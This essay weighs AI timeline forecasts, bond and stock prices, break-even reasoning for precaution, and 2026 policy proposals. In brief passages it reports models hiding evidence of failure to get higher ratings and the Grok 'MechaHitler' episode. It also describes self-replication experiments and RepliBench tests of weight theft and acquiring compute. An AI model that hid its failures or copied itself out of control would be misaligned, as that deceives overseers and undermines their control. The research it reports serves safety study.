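Cotra has been unusually open about her mistakes. Her 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors, compared the computing power needed to train human-level AI with estimates based on the brain and on evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that newer inputs moved the forecast's median date from 2053 to 2043, and describes even 2043 as on the late side. One of the main errors was underestimating how fast effective computing power, which includes gains from both more chips and better algorithms, would grow.

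Cotra's next forecast looked too low within weeks. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. The record then was about five hours. In February METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which it lowered to about 12 in early March after correcting a bug. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She now guessed more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

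She blamed her rule of thumb of roughly two doublings a year, the average since 2019, which gives 20 hours. The trend since 2024 would have given 43 hours, and the trend in 2025 alone would have given 54.

By November the longest horizon METR had reported was 27 hours, close to her January forecast and far below her correction. The comparison is not exact, because METR had switched to harder tasks and the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. But it is quite possible that she was roughly right the first time and overcorrected. Forecasters who have just been embarrassed by predicting progress that was too slow may be tempted to overcorrect too.

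### The sceptics' record

Gary Marcus's best-known prediction came in his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". As a forecast that progress was about to stall, the essay failed. Marcus defends it in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, where he says it argued that scale was not everything, that hallucinations and unreliability would persist, and that large language models would not lead to AGI without a new approach. Models did keep making things up, and later gains came partly from new kinds of training rather than size alone. But most of these claims had no date or measurable threshold, so they could stay true while models became far more capable than the title implied. Marcus has conceded that the essay did not anticipate how well a system like Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, might work.

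Marcus's predictions with dates are easier to judge. By his own count, sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 came true. He mentions, for example, that agents did not turn out to be reliable, which was a fair description of most of that year but went out of date within weeks. In July 2025 he called Eric Schmidt's forecast of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy", which was plainly wrong. Two larger tests are still open. He predicts that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered to bet against AGI by 2029.

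Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, changed his mind faster. In October 2025 he said that AGI was at least a decade away and that the industry was pretending its models were amazing. "It's slop," he said (Fortune, 2025). Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and compared their effect to a magnitude-9 earthquake. Wiblin, who had been preparing a video on why experts' timelines were getting longer, says it may be the worst-timed thing he has ever published.

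Karpathy's reversal on whether agents were useful shows how little warning even a well-placed expert may have of a change in what AI can do. His forecast about AGI is a separate claim, which nobody can score until 2035 unless AGI comes first.

Sceptics of the fastest forecasts have sometimes underestimated the pace of progress, even where their main point may be right. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that Anthropic's forecast, which still has a few months to run, would be clearly false by the middle of 2027. It instead expected that by early 2027 AI would roughly double the speed of research engineering and usually manage a task that takes a skilled engineer a full day. METR's November results suggest that AI had reached about that level before the end of 2026.

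### Why this says little about catastrophe

Someone who has forecast AI capabilities more accurately is more credible about when powerful AI will arrive. But forecasting a catastrophe also requires judging what such AI will do, whether people will notice and whether they can stop it, and nobody has a long record on those questions.

In the 2022 tournament, participants who were more accurate in the short run were neither more nor less worried about extinction, and the correlations were all close to zero. Many of the scored questions had nothing to do with AI, so this is a weak test of expertise in AI risk. Still, the results give no reason to trust either the worried or the calm forecasters more about extinction. The organizers also tried to bring the two camps together by having them argue, with prizes for accuracy, but Astral Codex Ten reports that they did not converge in most categories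 of risk.

Waiting for a record would take very long. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. After five years without one, the evidence favours the calmer forecaster by

*0.999⁵ ÷ 0.99⁵ ≈ 1.05*

or barely at all. Higher forecasts are a little easier to test. If Christiano's three years pass safely, someone who gave him even odds of being right about his 15%, against a rival who put the risk at zero, should lower those odds to about 46%.

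Only the intermediate steps can be scored now. *AI 2027* predicted that training agents to code and browse would also make them good hackers, and that models would sometimes hide evidence of failure so that they would be rated higher. Both have happened. It also predicted that deployed models would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users prodded them. Its own graders list a possible counterexample, the episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. People who worry about misalignment therefore have a fairly good record of predicting how models misbehave, which supports the early steps of their argument. The later steps, from misbehaviour to a takeover, remain untested.

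### Two earlier alarms

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, and withheld the full version, fearing people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. News outlets ran headlines calling it too dangerous to release. OpenAI had been more tentative, calling the decision an experiment and saying it was not sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

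Critics have cited GPT-2 ever since as a false alarm, and OpenAI's warning was wrong about that model. The uses OpenAI feared did become common a few years later, with much better models, so it predicted the kind of harm correctly but expected it too soon. The mistake did little harm, since the delay lasted only nine months. OpenAI never said that it had lost control of anything. Its warning was an early, informal version of threshold 1.

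The second, more strongly worded alarm came in December 2024, when Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They reported that agents built on two openly available models, from Meta and Alibaba, had made separate working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. Critics replied that the researchers had told the models to do it and had given them suitable tools and access to their own files. Copying files and starting a program are ordinary computer tasks and fall far short of escaping a company's control.

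Later tests measured the separate steps of self-replication. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tested whether models could obtain computing power and money, copy their weights out of a protected system and keep running afterwards. The best model could rent cloud computers and steal weights from weakly protected systems, but it struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. The institute concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving quickly.

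### Have predictions of doom always failed?

A common reply to such warnings is that people have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. The American preacher William Miller's followers expected the world to end on 22 October 1844. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. If the reference class is "predictions of doom", the success rate is zero, and it is sensible to think the next one very unlikely to come true.

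Anyone alive to check past predictions of human extinction will find that they all failed, however likely they were to come true. Imagine 100 planets that each receive 20 predictions of extinction, every one with a 10% chance of coming true. About 12 planets survive all 20, since 0.9²⁰ is about 12%. Historians on those 12 can truthfully report that all 20 predictions failed, as could historians on a planet where the predictions had no chance of coming true. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom show more generally that survivors will tend to underestimate the frequency of disasters that would have prevented them from existing.

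This weakens the argument considerably but does not defeat it entirely, partly because the selection effect hides only extinction. Famines, plagues and wars that kill a tenth of humanity leave plenty of witnesses, and many prophets predicted those too. Ehrlich's famines did not come on anything like the scale he described, which counts against his method whatever one thinks about extinction. Philosophers still disagree about whether survival itself is evidence. All 100 planets survive if the predictions are nonsense and only 12 do if they are not, so one could argue that our being alive favours nonsense by about eight to one. Others reply that we could not have found ourselves anything but alive.

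The more practical weakness is the choice of reference class. Miller calculated his date from the Bible, whereas warnings based on a known mechanism, from people who study it, have a different record.

**Nuclear near misses.** No nuclear war has followed the many warnings of one, but the archives show how close it came. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. The risk of war may still have been substantial, and people may have been lucky to escape it. One can also read the near misses as evidence that people step in at the last moment, but that is less comforting when a system acts faster than its operators, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

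In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a body set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people. Covid-19 appeared within months. Virologists had been warning about coronaviruses from bats since the SARS outbreak of 2003, though they could not say when a pandemic would happen. But in 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came.

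Some warnings also turn out wrong because people act on them. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so the worst forecasts did not come true, and this should not count against the scientists who made them.

Like the pandemic warnings, AI warnings come from specialists, describe a mechanism and follow smaller incidents of a related kind. But pandemics had killed millions before 2019, so experts could estimate how often to expect one, whereas no AI system has ever taken over anything that people could not take back. The narrower classes are a good reason to start from a higher probability than Miller's record would suggest, but they do not show how much higher.

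## Do financial markets expect a transformation or a catastrophe?

Unlike forecasters, who risk some credibility, investors lose money if they are wrong about AI. If they expected explosive growth or human extinction within a few years, they would save, borrow and bet differently, and prices would move. Bond prices give little sign that investors expect either soon, though prices might not reflect such expectations for several reasons.

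### Why interest rates should rise

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, make the main argument. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has less reason to save, and someone who expects to be dead has none. If many people thought either, fewer would lend and more would want to borrow. The real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, would then have to rise until enough people were willing to lend. In its simplest form, the relation is

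*real rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + factor × yearly growth in consumption*

Impatience is how much people prefer having something now to having it next year. The factor measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With a factor of 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. Economists usually put the factor between 0.5 and 5.

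With 1% impatience, 2% growth, a factor of 1 and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. Adding a 10% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 13%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by over 30% a year, and growth that fast would raise the rate to at least 31%.

They also tested the growth part of the formula. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher long-term real rates tended to come before faster growth, and forecasts from 89 countries show a similar link. But the data include no country where people expected growth of 30% a year, so applying the formula to such growth means extrapolating far beyond what was tested.

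Even in theory, expecting transformative AI might not raise interest rates. Uncertainty about future income makes people save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. AI might also create goods so desirable that money stays valuable to people however rich they become. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a related objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". Such new goods would weaken the link between growth and interest rates, but expected extinction would still raise rates.

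### What current rates imply

In a January 2023 essay that became the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

Rates have risen since, but remain far below 13%. According to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026), inflation-linked US government bonds yielded between 2.58% and 3.19% on 23 November. The ten-year yield was 2.78%, well below its record of 4.41% in January 2000.

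The 13% in the example assumes a 10% risk in every year of the bond's life, which is more than most worried people expect. If the total chance of extinction before a bond matures is *p*, the extra yield that lenders should demand is about

*−ln(1 − p) ÷ years to maturity*

| | Five-year bond | Ten-year bond | Thirty-year bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra yield for a 15% risk within three years and none later | 3.3 points | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |
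| Extra yield for a 10% risk spread evenly over ten years and none later | 1.1 points | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| Actual real yield, November 2026 | 2.58% | 2.78% | 3.19% |

The first row uses the probability and period from Christiano's September estimate, though he was estimating the chance of a catastrophic loss of control, which need not mean extinction. If investors expected a danger that close, five-year yields should be well above thirty-year yields. Actual yields rise with maturity, so investors as a group evidently do not expect such a danger.

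The second row uses Hubinger's 10%, and the bond market is nearly useless for detecting a risk of that size. It would add about one percentage point to the ten-year real yield, which rose by about that much in the past year, and that rise has several ordinary explanations. A 10% chance of transformative growth within ten years would be just as hard to detect, because it would add only about one point to the yield even if the growth made people so rich that a bond's payout meant nothing to them. Low rates are therefore evidence against confident predictions, but they are compatible with a risk that most people would find alarming.

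### Is AI behind the rise in yields?

At an auction on 19 November, the US Treasury sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest since 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). Investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December.

Mint's *Inflation isn’t causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* (2026) mainly blames the government's $40 trillion debt, along with heavy borrowing by companies, some of it for AI. Dolan gives AI a larger role in *Bond yields may finally be baking in an AI world*, arguing that data centre spending and expected productivity gains are raising the interest rate at which saving and investment balance.

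Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, used a fall in AI shares in early November to test whether AI had been pushing yields up. Investors were worried about tighter rules for data centres, so if it had, yields should have dropped that week. They barely moved, and Brooks concludes that government deficits are pushing yields up. One week is weak evidence, but even if Dolan is right, he is describing an investment boom with a lasting gain in productivity, which is far from growth of 30% a year and has nothing to do with extinction.

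### What happens to yields when a new model appears

Many things affect interest rates, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at how rates change when news about AI arrives. The latest version of their paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how US government bond yields moved from several weeks before each release to several weeks after, and compared the result with movements around 5,000 sets of dates drawn at random from the same years.

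Long-term yields fell after the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors had taken the releases as a sign that explosive growth or extinction was closer. In the 15 trading days on either side of a release, random dates would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on each side, they would do so 13% of the time, so the longer-lasting effect is less certain.

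Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI earlier or later around the time of each release. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases when the date moved earlier, and showed no clear change around the other 13. The direction of the pattern stayed the same whichever three releases they left out. The 2025 version of the study, which used only releases from 2023 and 2024, also found that yields fell.

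In the simplest economic model, each release made investors expect slower growth in consumption, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. To explain the result through extreme outcomes alone, the yearly chance would have to fall by about 0.1 percentage points per release, or 2.9 points over all 30. Investors would then have had to start in 2022 with a chance of at least 2.9% a year, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi also find the model's estimates surprisingly large, and they discuss other explanations:

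- **Uneven gains.** AI may enrich people who own shares while those who rely on bonds and wages expect to lose income, and therefore save more.
- **More saving by the rich.** Wealthy households save a larger share of what they gain, and some of that money goes into bonds.
- **Safer government debt.** Faster growth would help the government repay what it owes. Kung, Lustig and Paron propose this in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.

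All three would allow yields to fall while investors expected faster growth, but each has a problem. The first two would be more convincing if share prices had jumped around the releases, but neither the S&P 500 nor the chipmaker Nvidia showed a clear pattern. The third should have made it cheaper to insure US government debt against default, but that price showed no clear pattern either. A follow-up, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), adds another puzzle, since yields fell around releases of models that companies kept to themselves but rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

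The study gives fairly good evidence that bond investors react to AI, but nobody has established what they are reacting to. Their reaction is also the opposite of what the simple theory predicts for either explosive growth or extinction.

### What high share prices show

AI share prices seem to reflect more dramatic expectations. According to a passage quoted in NextDraft's *The Ante Establishment* (2026), AI-linked firms gained $27 trillion in value in three years, equal to 36% of the whole US stock market. The passage cites two Goldman Sachs analysts who say future earnings could justify such prices, but adds that expecting profits that large takes extreme optimism.

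Companies could make very large profits without a transformation. If investors pay $20 for each dollar of yearly profit, an extra $27 trillion in value requires about $1.35 trillion a year in extra profit. That would be enormous for the companies, but it is only about 1% of what the world produces. The prices may also be too high, but *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) explains that this is hard to establish, because when a share looks expensive, the market may have mispriced it or the analyst's model of its value may be wrong.

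Nor do high prices show that investors feel safe. Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) considers whether investors pay extra for AI shares because those shares would do well in an AI disaster that hurt everyone else. And growth and danger can cancel out. For a company that pays out all its profit, the price per dollar of yearly profit is roughly

*1 ÷ (required return + yearly chance of extinction − yearly growth in profit)*

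In an invented example where investors require an 8% return, stocks are worth 20 times expected profits if profits grow 3% a year and there is no risk of catastrophe. They are worth the same with a 10% yearly risk if growth is 13%. Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, makes a similar point. He calculates that even someone who expects doom can justify the American stock market's price of about 20 times expected profits, but he concedes that he finds interest rates harder to explain.

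### Cowen's challenge

In August 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen challenged people who fear an AI catastrophe to bet on it. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, he suggests they keep most of their savings in ordinary investments and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options. A put option is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a certain date, so it becomes valuable if the market crashes. He suspects these people don't buy them because, deep down, they don't expect things to be that bad.

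The science writer Tom Chivers had already replied that he thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, so betting against shares would lose money. If AI kills everyone instead, nobody would be left to collect the winnings. Cowen answers that most bad scenarios include a frightening crisis well before the end, when the options could be sold at a profit.

The challenge therefore tests whether someone expects a crash that people survive. Suppose the stock market stands at 100 and an option to sell at 60 within a year costs 50 cents. A buyer spends $5,000 on 10,000 options. If the market falls to 40, each option pays $20 and the buyer collects $200,000. At these invented prices, the bet makes money on average only if the chance of such a crash is above 2.5% a year. Someone who fears sudden extinction but puts the chance of a survivable crash below 2.5% can refuse the bet without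 being inconsistent.

Some people believe that AI would control all infrastructure before anyone began to worry. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen replies that these people are already worried, and asks why growing evidence would persuade them and nobody else. This is a fair question for anyone who hopes that warning shots will persuade governments. But governments and the public can become alarmed without a stock market crash, as they did in the autumn of 2026.

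Many worried people have bet on part of their view. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, says that people concerned with AI safety gave him mostly optimistic investment advice, such as "buy Nvidia", and that it paid off well. Strange Loop Canon's *betting on ai risk* lists such bets as one of two standard answers to the challenge; the other is that markets cannot price an event nobody can foresee. Cowen dismisses these purchases as easy bets, because shares usually earn a normal return even if the buyer's theory is wrong. Still, the purchases show that some people acted on their belief in rapid progress, though not on their belief in catastrophe.

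Whether people worried about AI buy options is evidence about their sincerity or their grasp of finance, but very weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

### How far the replies go

Low interest rates seem to suggest that neither extinction nor explosive growth is near. But investors can have trouble collecting on a correct bet, which mainly weakens the evidence against extinction. Normally, investors who spot a wrong price profit by trading on it, and their trades correct the price. Those who are right about extinction get paid only if other investors come to agree with them before it happens. They could borrow and spend the money now, but few people can borrow enough to affect a market this size. Investors who are right about explosive growth can collect, though the money may matter less to them once everyone is rich.

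The limits on traders weaken both conclusions, but mostly for distant dates. A fund manager who bet in 2023 on a transformation in the 2040s would have to explain years of losses to clients. A bet on 2027 or 2028 involves a much shorter wait, so these limits poorly explain why market prices don't reflect the shortest timelines.

Markets can also be wrong, which weakens both conclusions. In August 2020 investors bought 30-year US government bonds at a yield of 1.406%. Richter (2026) reports in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction* that by July 2026 those bonds were worth about 48 cents on the dollar. Investors had failed to foresee a return of inflation, even though that has happened many times before, and they have no experience of superintelligence.

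If the gains go to a few people, or if new goods keep money valuable, a calm bond market is weaker evidence against rapid growth, but its value as evidence against extinction doesn't change. So it is slightly better evidence against extinction than against rapid growth in theory, but slightly worse in practice, because fewer people could profit from correcting a market that underestimated the risk of extinction.

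### How much weight to give prices

Market prices deserve some weight, but less than their reputation suggests. Suppose someone puts the chance of explosive growth or extinction within five years at 10%. They think the chance of yields this low would be 60% if either were coming, because markets might miss it, and 95% if neither were. Bayes' rule lowers their 10% to about 7%.

Someone who is nearly certain of a transformation by 2028 should be more troubled, and should be able to explain why so many investors are passing up a chance to profit. Investors may lack the information. For example, they can read METR's conclusion about Anthropic but not the redacted evidence behind it.

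Prices would become much more informative if five-year real yields rose several percentage points above thirty-year ones and neither central bank policy nor a debt crisis explained the gap. Even then, prices would not show whether investors expected abundance or extinction, since either expectation would raise real rates.

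## What should be done when the date is uncertain?

People insure their homes without expecting a fire, because the premium is small and the loss would be ruinous. Similarly, someone can think an AI catastrophe unlikely and still want governments to act this year. Governments would still have to judge how likely a catastrophe must be before the benefits of a particular action outweigh its drawbacks.

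### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe if nobody acts, *L* the loss it would cause, *e* the share of that loss that acting would prevent, and *C* the cost of acting. On average, acting saves *p × e × L*, so it pays when

*p > C ÷ (e × L)*

Suppose acting costs 1 unit, a catastrophe would cost 100, and acting would prevent a fifth of that loss. Acting is then worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 1 ÷ (0.2 × 100), or 5%. Someone who is 93% sure that no catastrophe is coming should still act, because they give it a 7% chance.

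These numbers are invented. Public argument is mostly about *p*, but how well the action works matters just as much.

| Share of the loss that acting prevents | Side effect | Acting pays if the chance of catastrophe is above |
|---|---|---|
| One half | None | 2% |
| One fifth | None | 5% |
| One twentieth | None | 20% |
| Less than one hundredth | None | It never pays |
| One fifth | Causes a catastrophe in 1% of the cases that would have ended well | About 9.5% |

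The last row covers an action that can backfire. If a careful company stops, for example, a careless one may take the lead and cause a disaster that would not have happened otherwise. If acting does more harm than good even when the danger is real, it is not justified, however likely the danger is.

The risk of backfire still matters when the stakes are higher. If the loss is 10,000 and nothing can backfire, the break-even probability drops to 0.05%, and almost any precaution looks worthwhile. But a backfire would then cause a loss of 10,000 too. With the same 1% chance of one, the break-even is still about 4.8%, and even an infinite loss would barely lower it. At such high stakes, the cost of an action hardly matters compared with whether it prevents more danger than it creates.

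Anyone arguing for urgency also has to show that acting now is better than acting next year. Suppose that after a year people would know whether the danger was real, but acting then would prevent only a tenth of the loss. Those who wait would act only if the danger was real, so waiting is worth *p* × (10 − 1), against 20*p* − 1 for acting now. Acting now is better if *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. If action would be useless after a year, the threshold is 5% again. If it would work just as well, waiting is always better. Christiano's case for slowing down now depends on whether delay would make action less effective. He thinks a dangerous system could leak or be stolen once a company has built it.

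### The date with a 10% chance

Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, argues that forecasters should lead with the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, rather than the median date they usually emphasize. He says the world needs a treaty banning superintelligence by that earlier date, because AGI could automate AI research and superintelligence would soon follow. Writing in January, he placed the 10% date in 2026, using the early end of a forecast's 80% range, which leaves a 10% chance of an even earlier arrival. Like Yudkowsky, he borrows Russell's alien analogy. He thinks people would be doing far more to prepare if there were a 10% chance of aliens landing this year.

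The 10% date can be much earlier than the median. If the chance of arrival is the same every month, the 10% date comes after about 15% of the median waiting time. It is 18 months away if the median is ten years, and seven months away if the median is four years. Anyone who aims to be ready by the median accepts an even chance of being too late. Engineers don't accept those odds when they build sea walls, and Colbourn is right that they are unacceptable for a treaty too.

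But the chance of catastrophe also depends on how likely AGI is to cause one. Marcus Abramovitch, who commented on the post, put the chance of AGI in 2026 at no more than 10%, and the chance of doom if AGI came at no more than 10%. Together these give at most a 1% chance of doom, which is below the break-even in the example. Colbourn replied that many informed people give higher figures. That is true, but the argument then depends on those figures and not on the choice of deadline.

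Another commenter, fergusq, objected to the forecasts themselves. One forecast was for when a single system would pass a Turing test, do well on school mathematics, solve some language puzzles and finish an old video game. A company could train a model for those four tasks without getting any closer to automating AI research. Colbourn agreed that he had left out the step from AGI to self-improvement, and he added it. Fergusq's suggestion to forecast automated research directly is better, and the AI Futures Project roughly does this with its "superhuman AI researcher" milestone.

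The larger weakness is that 10% is not the right threshold for every action. A reporting rule that imposes almost no burden may be worth having at a 1% risk, while a worldwide halt needs a much higher risk to justify it. Colbourn sets one deadline for the most disruptive action on the list and says little about what would be lost if AGI turned out to be decades away.

His deadlines would also usually pass before AGI arrived, even if the forecasts behind them were perfect. Each has a 90% chance of being too early, so someone who set a new one whenever the last expired would see nine pass, on average, before AGI arrived. The year 2026 is nearly over, and AI still cannot replace a company's best researchers. This doesn't discredit a 10% forecast, but people who heard the word "deadline" may remember it as a failed prediction.

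### What a false alarm would cost

The most obvious drawback of slowing down is that people would get AI's benefits later or not at all. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lose about 6 million lives. With around 8 billion people alive, a one-year delay would be expected to save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points, even without counting future generations. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the required reduction would still be under 0.4 points. That is a small reduction for a delay that makes AI safer, but a delay that only lets a rival catch up would not achieve it.

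Alarm can also lead legislators to rush and pass bad laws, which may ban harmless tools or miss dangerous ones and can stay in force after the alarm has passed. The US government has not settled what it wants to regulate. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, an executive order of 29 September told officials to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days.

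Some remedies would concentrate power. If governments license only a few companies, those companies gain protection from competitors. A worldwide halt would need inspectors with access to data centres everywhere. Scher and colleagues, who propose such a halt, admit that it "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the present race creates more. They also expect that the United States would give up its lead, inspections would expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer.

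A failed warning may also damage the credibility of the people who gave it. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes that some of the least sensible voices dominated the debate about AI risk in 2023 and 2024, used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and called for extreme measures without evidence to justify them. He says a backlash was inevitable. He runs one of the companies those measures would have stopped, so he is not a neutral judge.

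Research on weather warnings gives mixed support to the fear that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12–29% more deaths. But Dow and Cutter, in *Crying Wolf* (1998), studied hurricane evacuations in the Carolinas and found that earlier false alarms had little effect on whether people left.

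In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Making false alarms slightly rarer did not significantly affect whether participants followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions.

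AI warnings differ from all of these because nobody receives hundreds of them and sees which come true. Still, the experiment suggests a warning should include a probability. Colbourn gave one, but Amodei didn't when he warned that a swarm might be able to take over the internet. If the period he warned about passes without this happening, nobody will be able to tell whether he was wrong or had meant a 10% chance.

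### Plans for an early date and a late one

Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it relies entirely on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later. He adds that he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027.

Some work is useful whether the danger is near or years away. A thief could steal a model's weights in 2027 or in 2035, so better security helps either way. When Anthropic delayed training its next model, it also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Rehearsing an emergency shutdown and agreeing on how to report incidents would be just as useful in ten years as now.

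Other choices are bets on whether the date is early or late. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in alignment is betting that it is late, and so is a government that gives a standards body three years to agree on its tests. A campaigner who uses up all their savings and political goodwill trying to get a halt by spring is betting that it is early.

An invented example shows when betting on one date makes sense. Suppose the early bet is worth 10 if the crucial events come within two years and nothing otherwise, the late bet is worth 10 if they come later and nothing otherwise, and a plan for both is worth 7 either way. The plan for both is best if the chance that they come within two years is between 30% and 70%. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028 falls inside that range, so even forecasters with some of the shortest timelines have reason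 to prepare for both. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel would favour the late bet.

One person doesn't have to prepare for every possible date, however. In a field of thousands, some people can prepare for 2027 and others for 2040, which will probably work better than having everyone follow the same compromise.

### Why companies don't slow down alone

The July letter from company employees, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing no matter what its rival does. Racing wins the market if the rival slows down, and keeps the company from falling behind if the rival races. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did. Only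 an outside penalty, such as a law, can change the result of a single round.

Statements by company heads suggest a different game. Demis Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. In February Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. If both mean it, they would rather slow down together than win the race, which makes this what game theorists call an assurance game. Each company would then slow down if it had good evidence that the others had, and inspectors could provide that evidence. If the leaders don't mean it, inspectors could still show who is cheating but couldn't make them stop.

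There is some reason to doubt that Anthropic would support what Amodei now proposes. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, says that the company's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), it was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophe was imminent. Bullock praises Amodei's proposal but predicts that Anthropic will oppose it in practice. To test this, he suggests writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

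### The responses on offer

The main proposals of late 2026 differ in who has to agree and in which timelines they suit.

| Response | Who has to agree | If AI becomes uncontrollable in 2027 | If that takes until the 2030s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Each company | May give a warning but cannot stop a project | Useful if they keep their access |
| Building the means to pause later | Governments, with help from companies and chipmakers | Probably not ready | Very useful |
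| A law to pace development | Congress and the president | Probably too late | Useful if it is strict enough |
| An immediate pause | The leading companies, then governments | Buys time | Costs years of benefits and is hard to sustain |
| A ban on superintelligence | Most of the world | Probably too late | Effective only with worldwide enforcement |

Amodei compares outside evaluators to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Hassabis has proposed going further, with an industry-wide body that would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. At the end of September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence,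 as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor, and oversight by an independent board committee.

The best argument for evaluators is that every stronger measure needs them, since companies won't slow down for long without proof that their rivals have too. They are also cheap and already at work. Their main weakness is that they can only observe. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard points out that it doesn't set up a common auditor or require a single testing method. Amodei himself says that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project worry that, because nobody can yet reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be, outside approval might amount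 to "safety-washing", in which companies get a certificate and carry on as before.

The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter asked for the tools to slow down, not for a slowdown. The best argument for preparing these tools comes from Mowshowitz, who writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without groundwork, people will either be unable to coordinate when they need to or have to use much worse methods.

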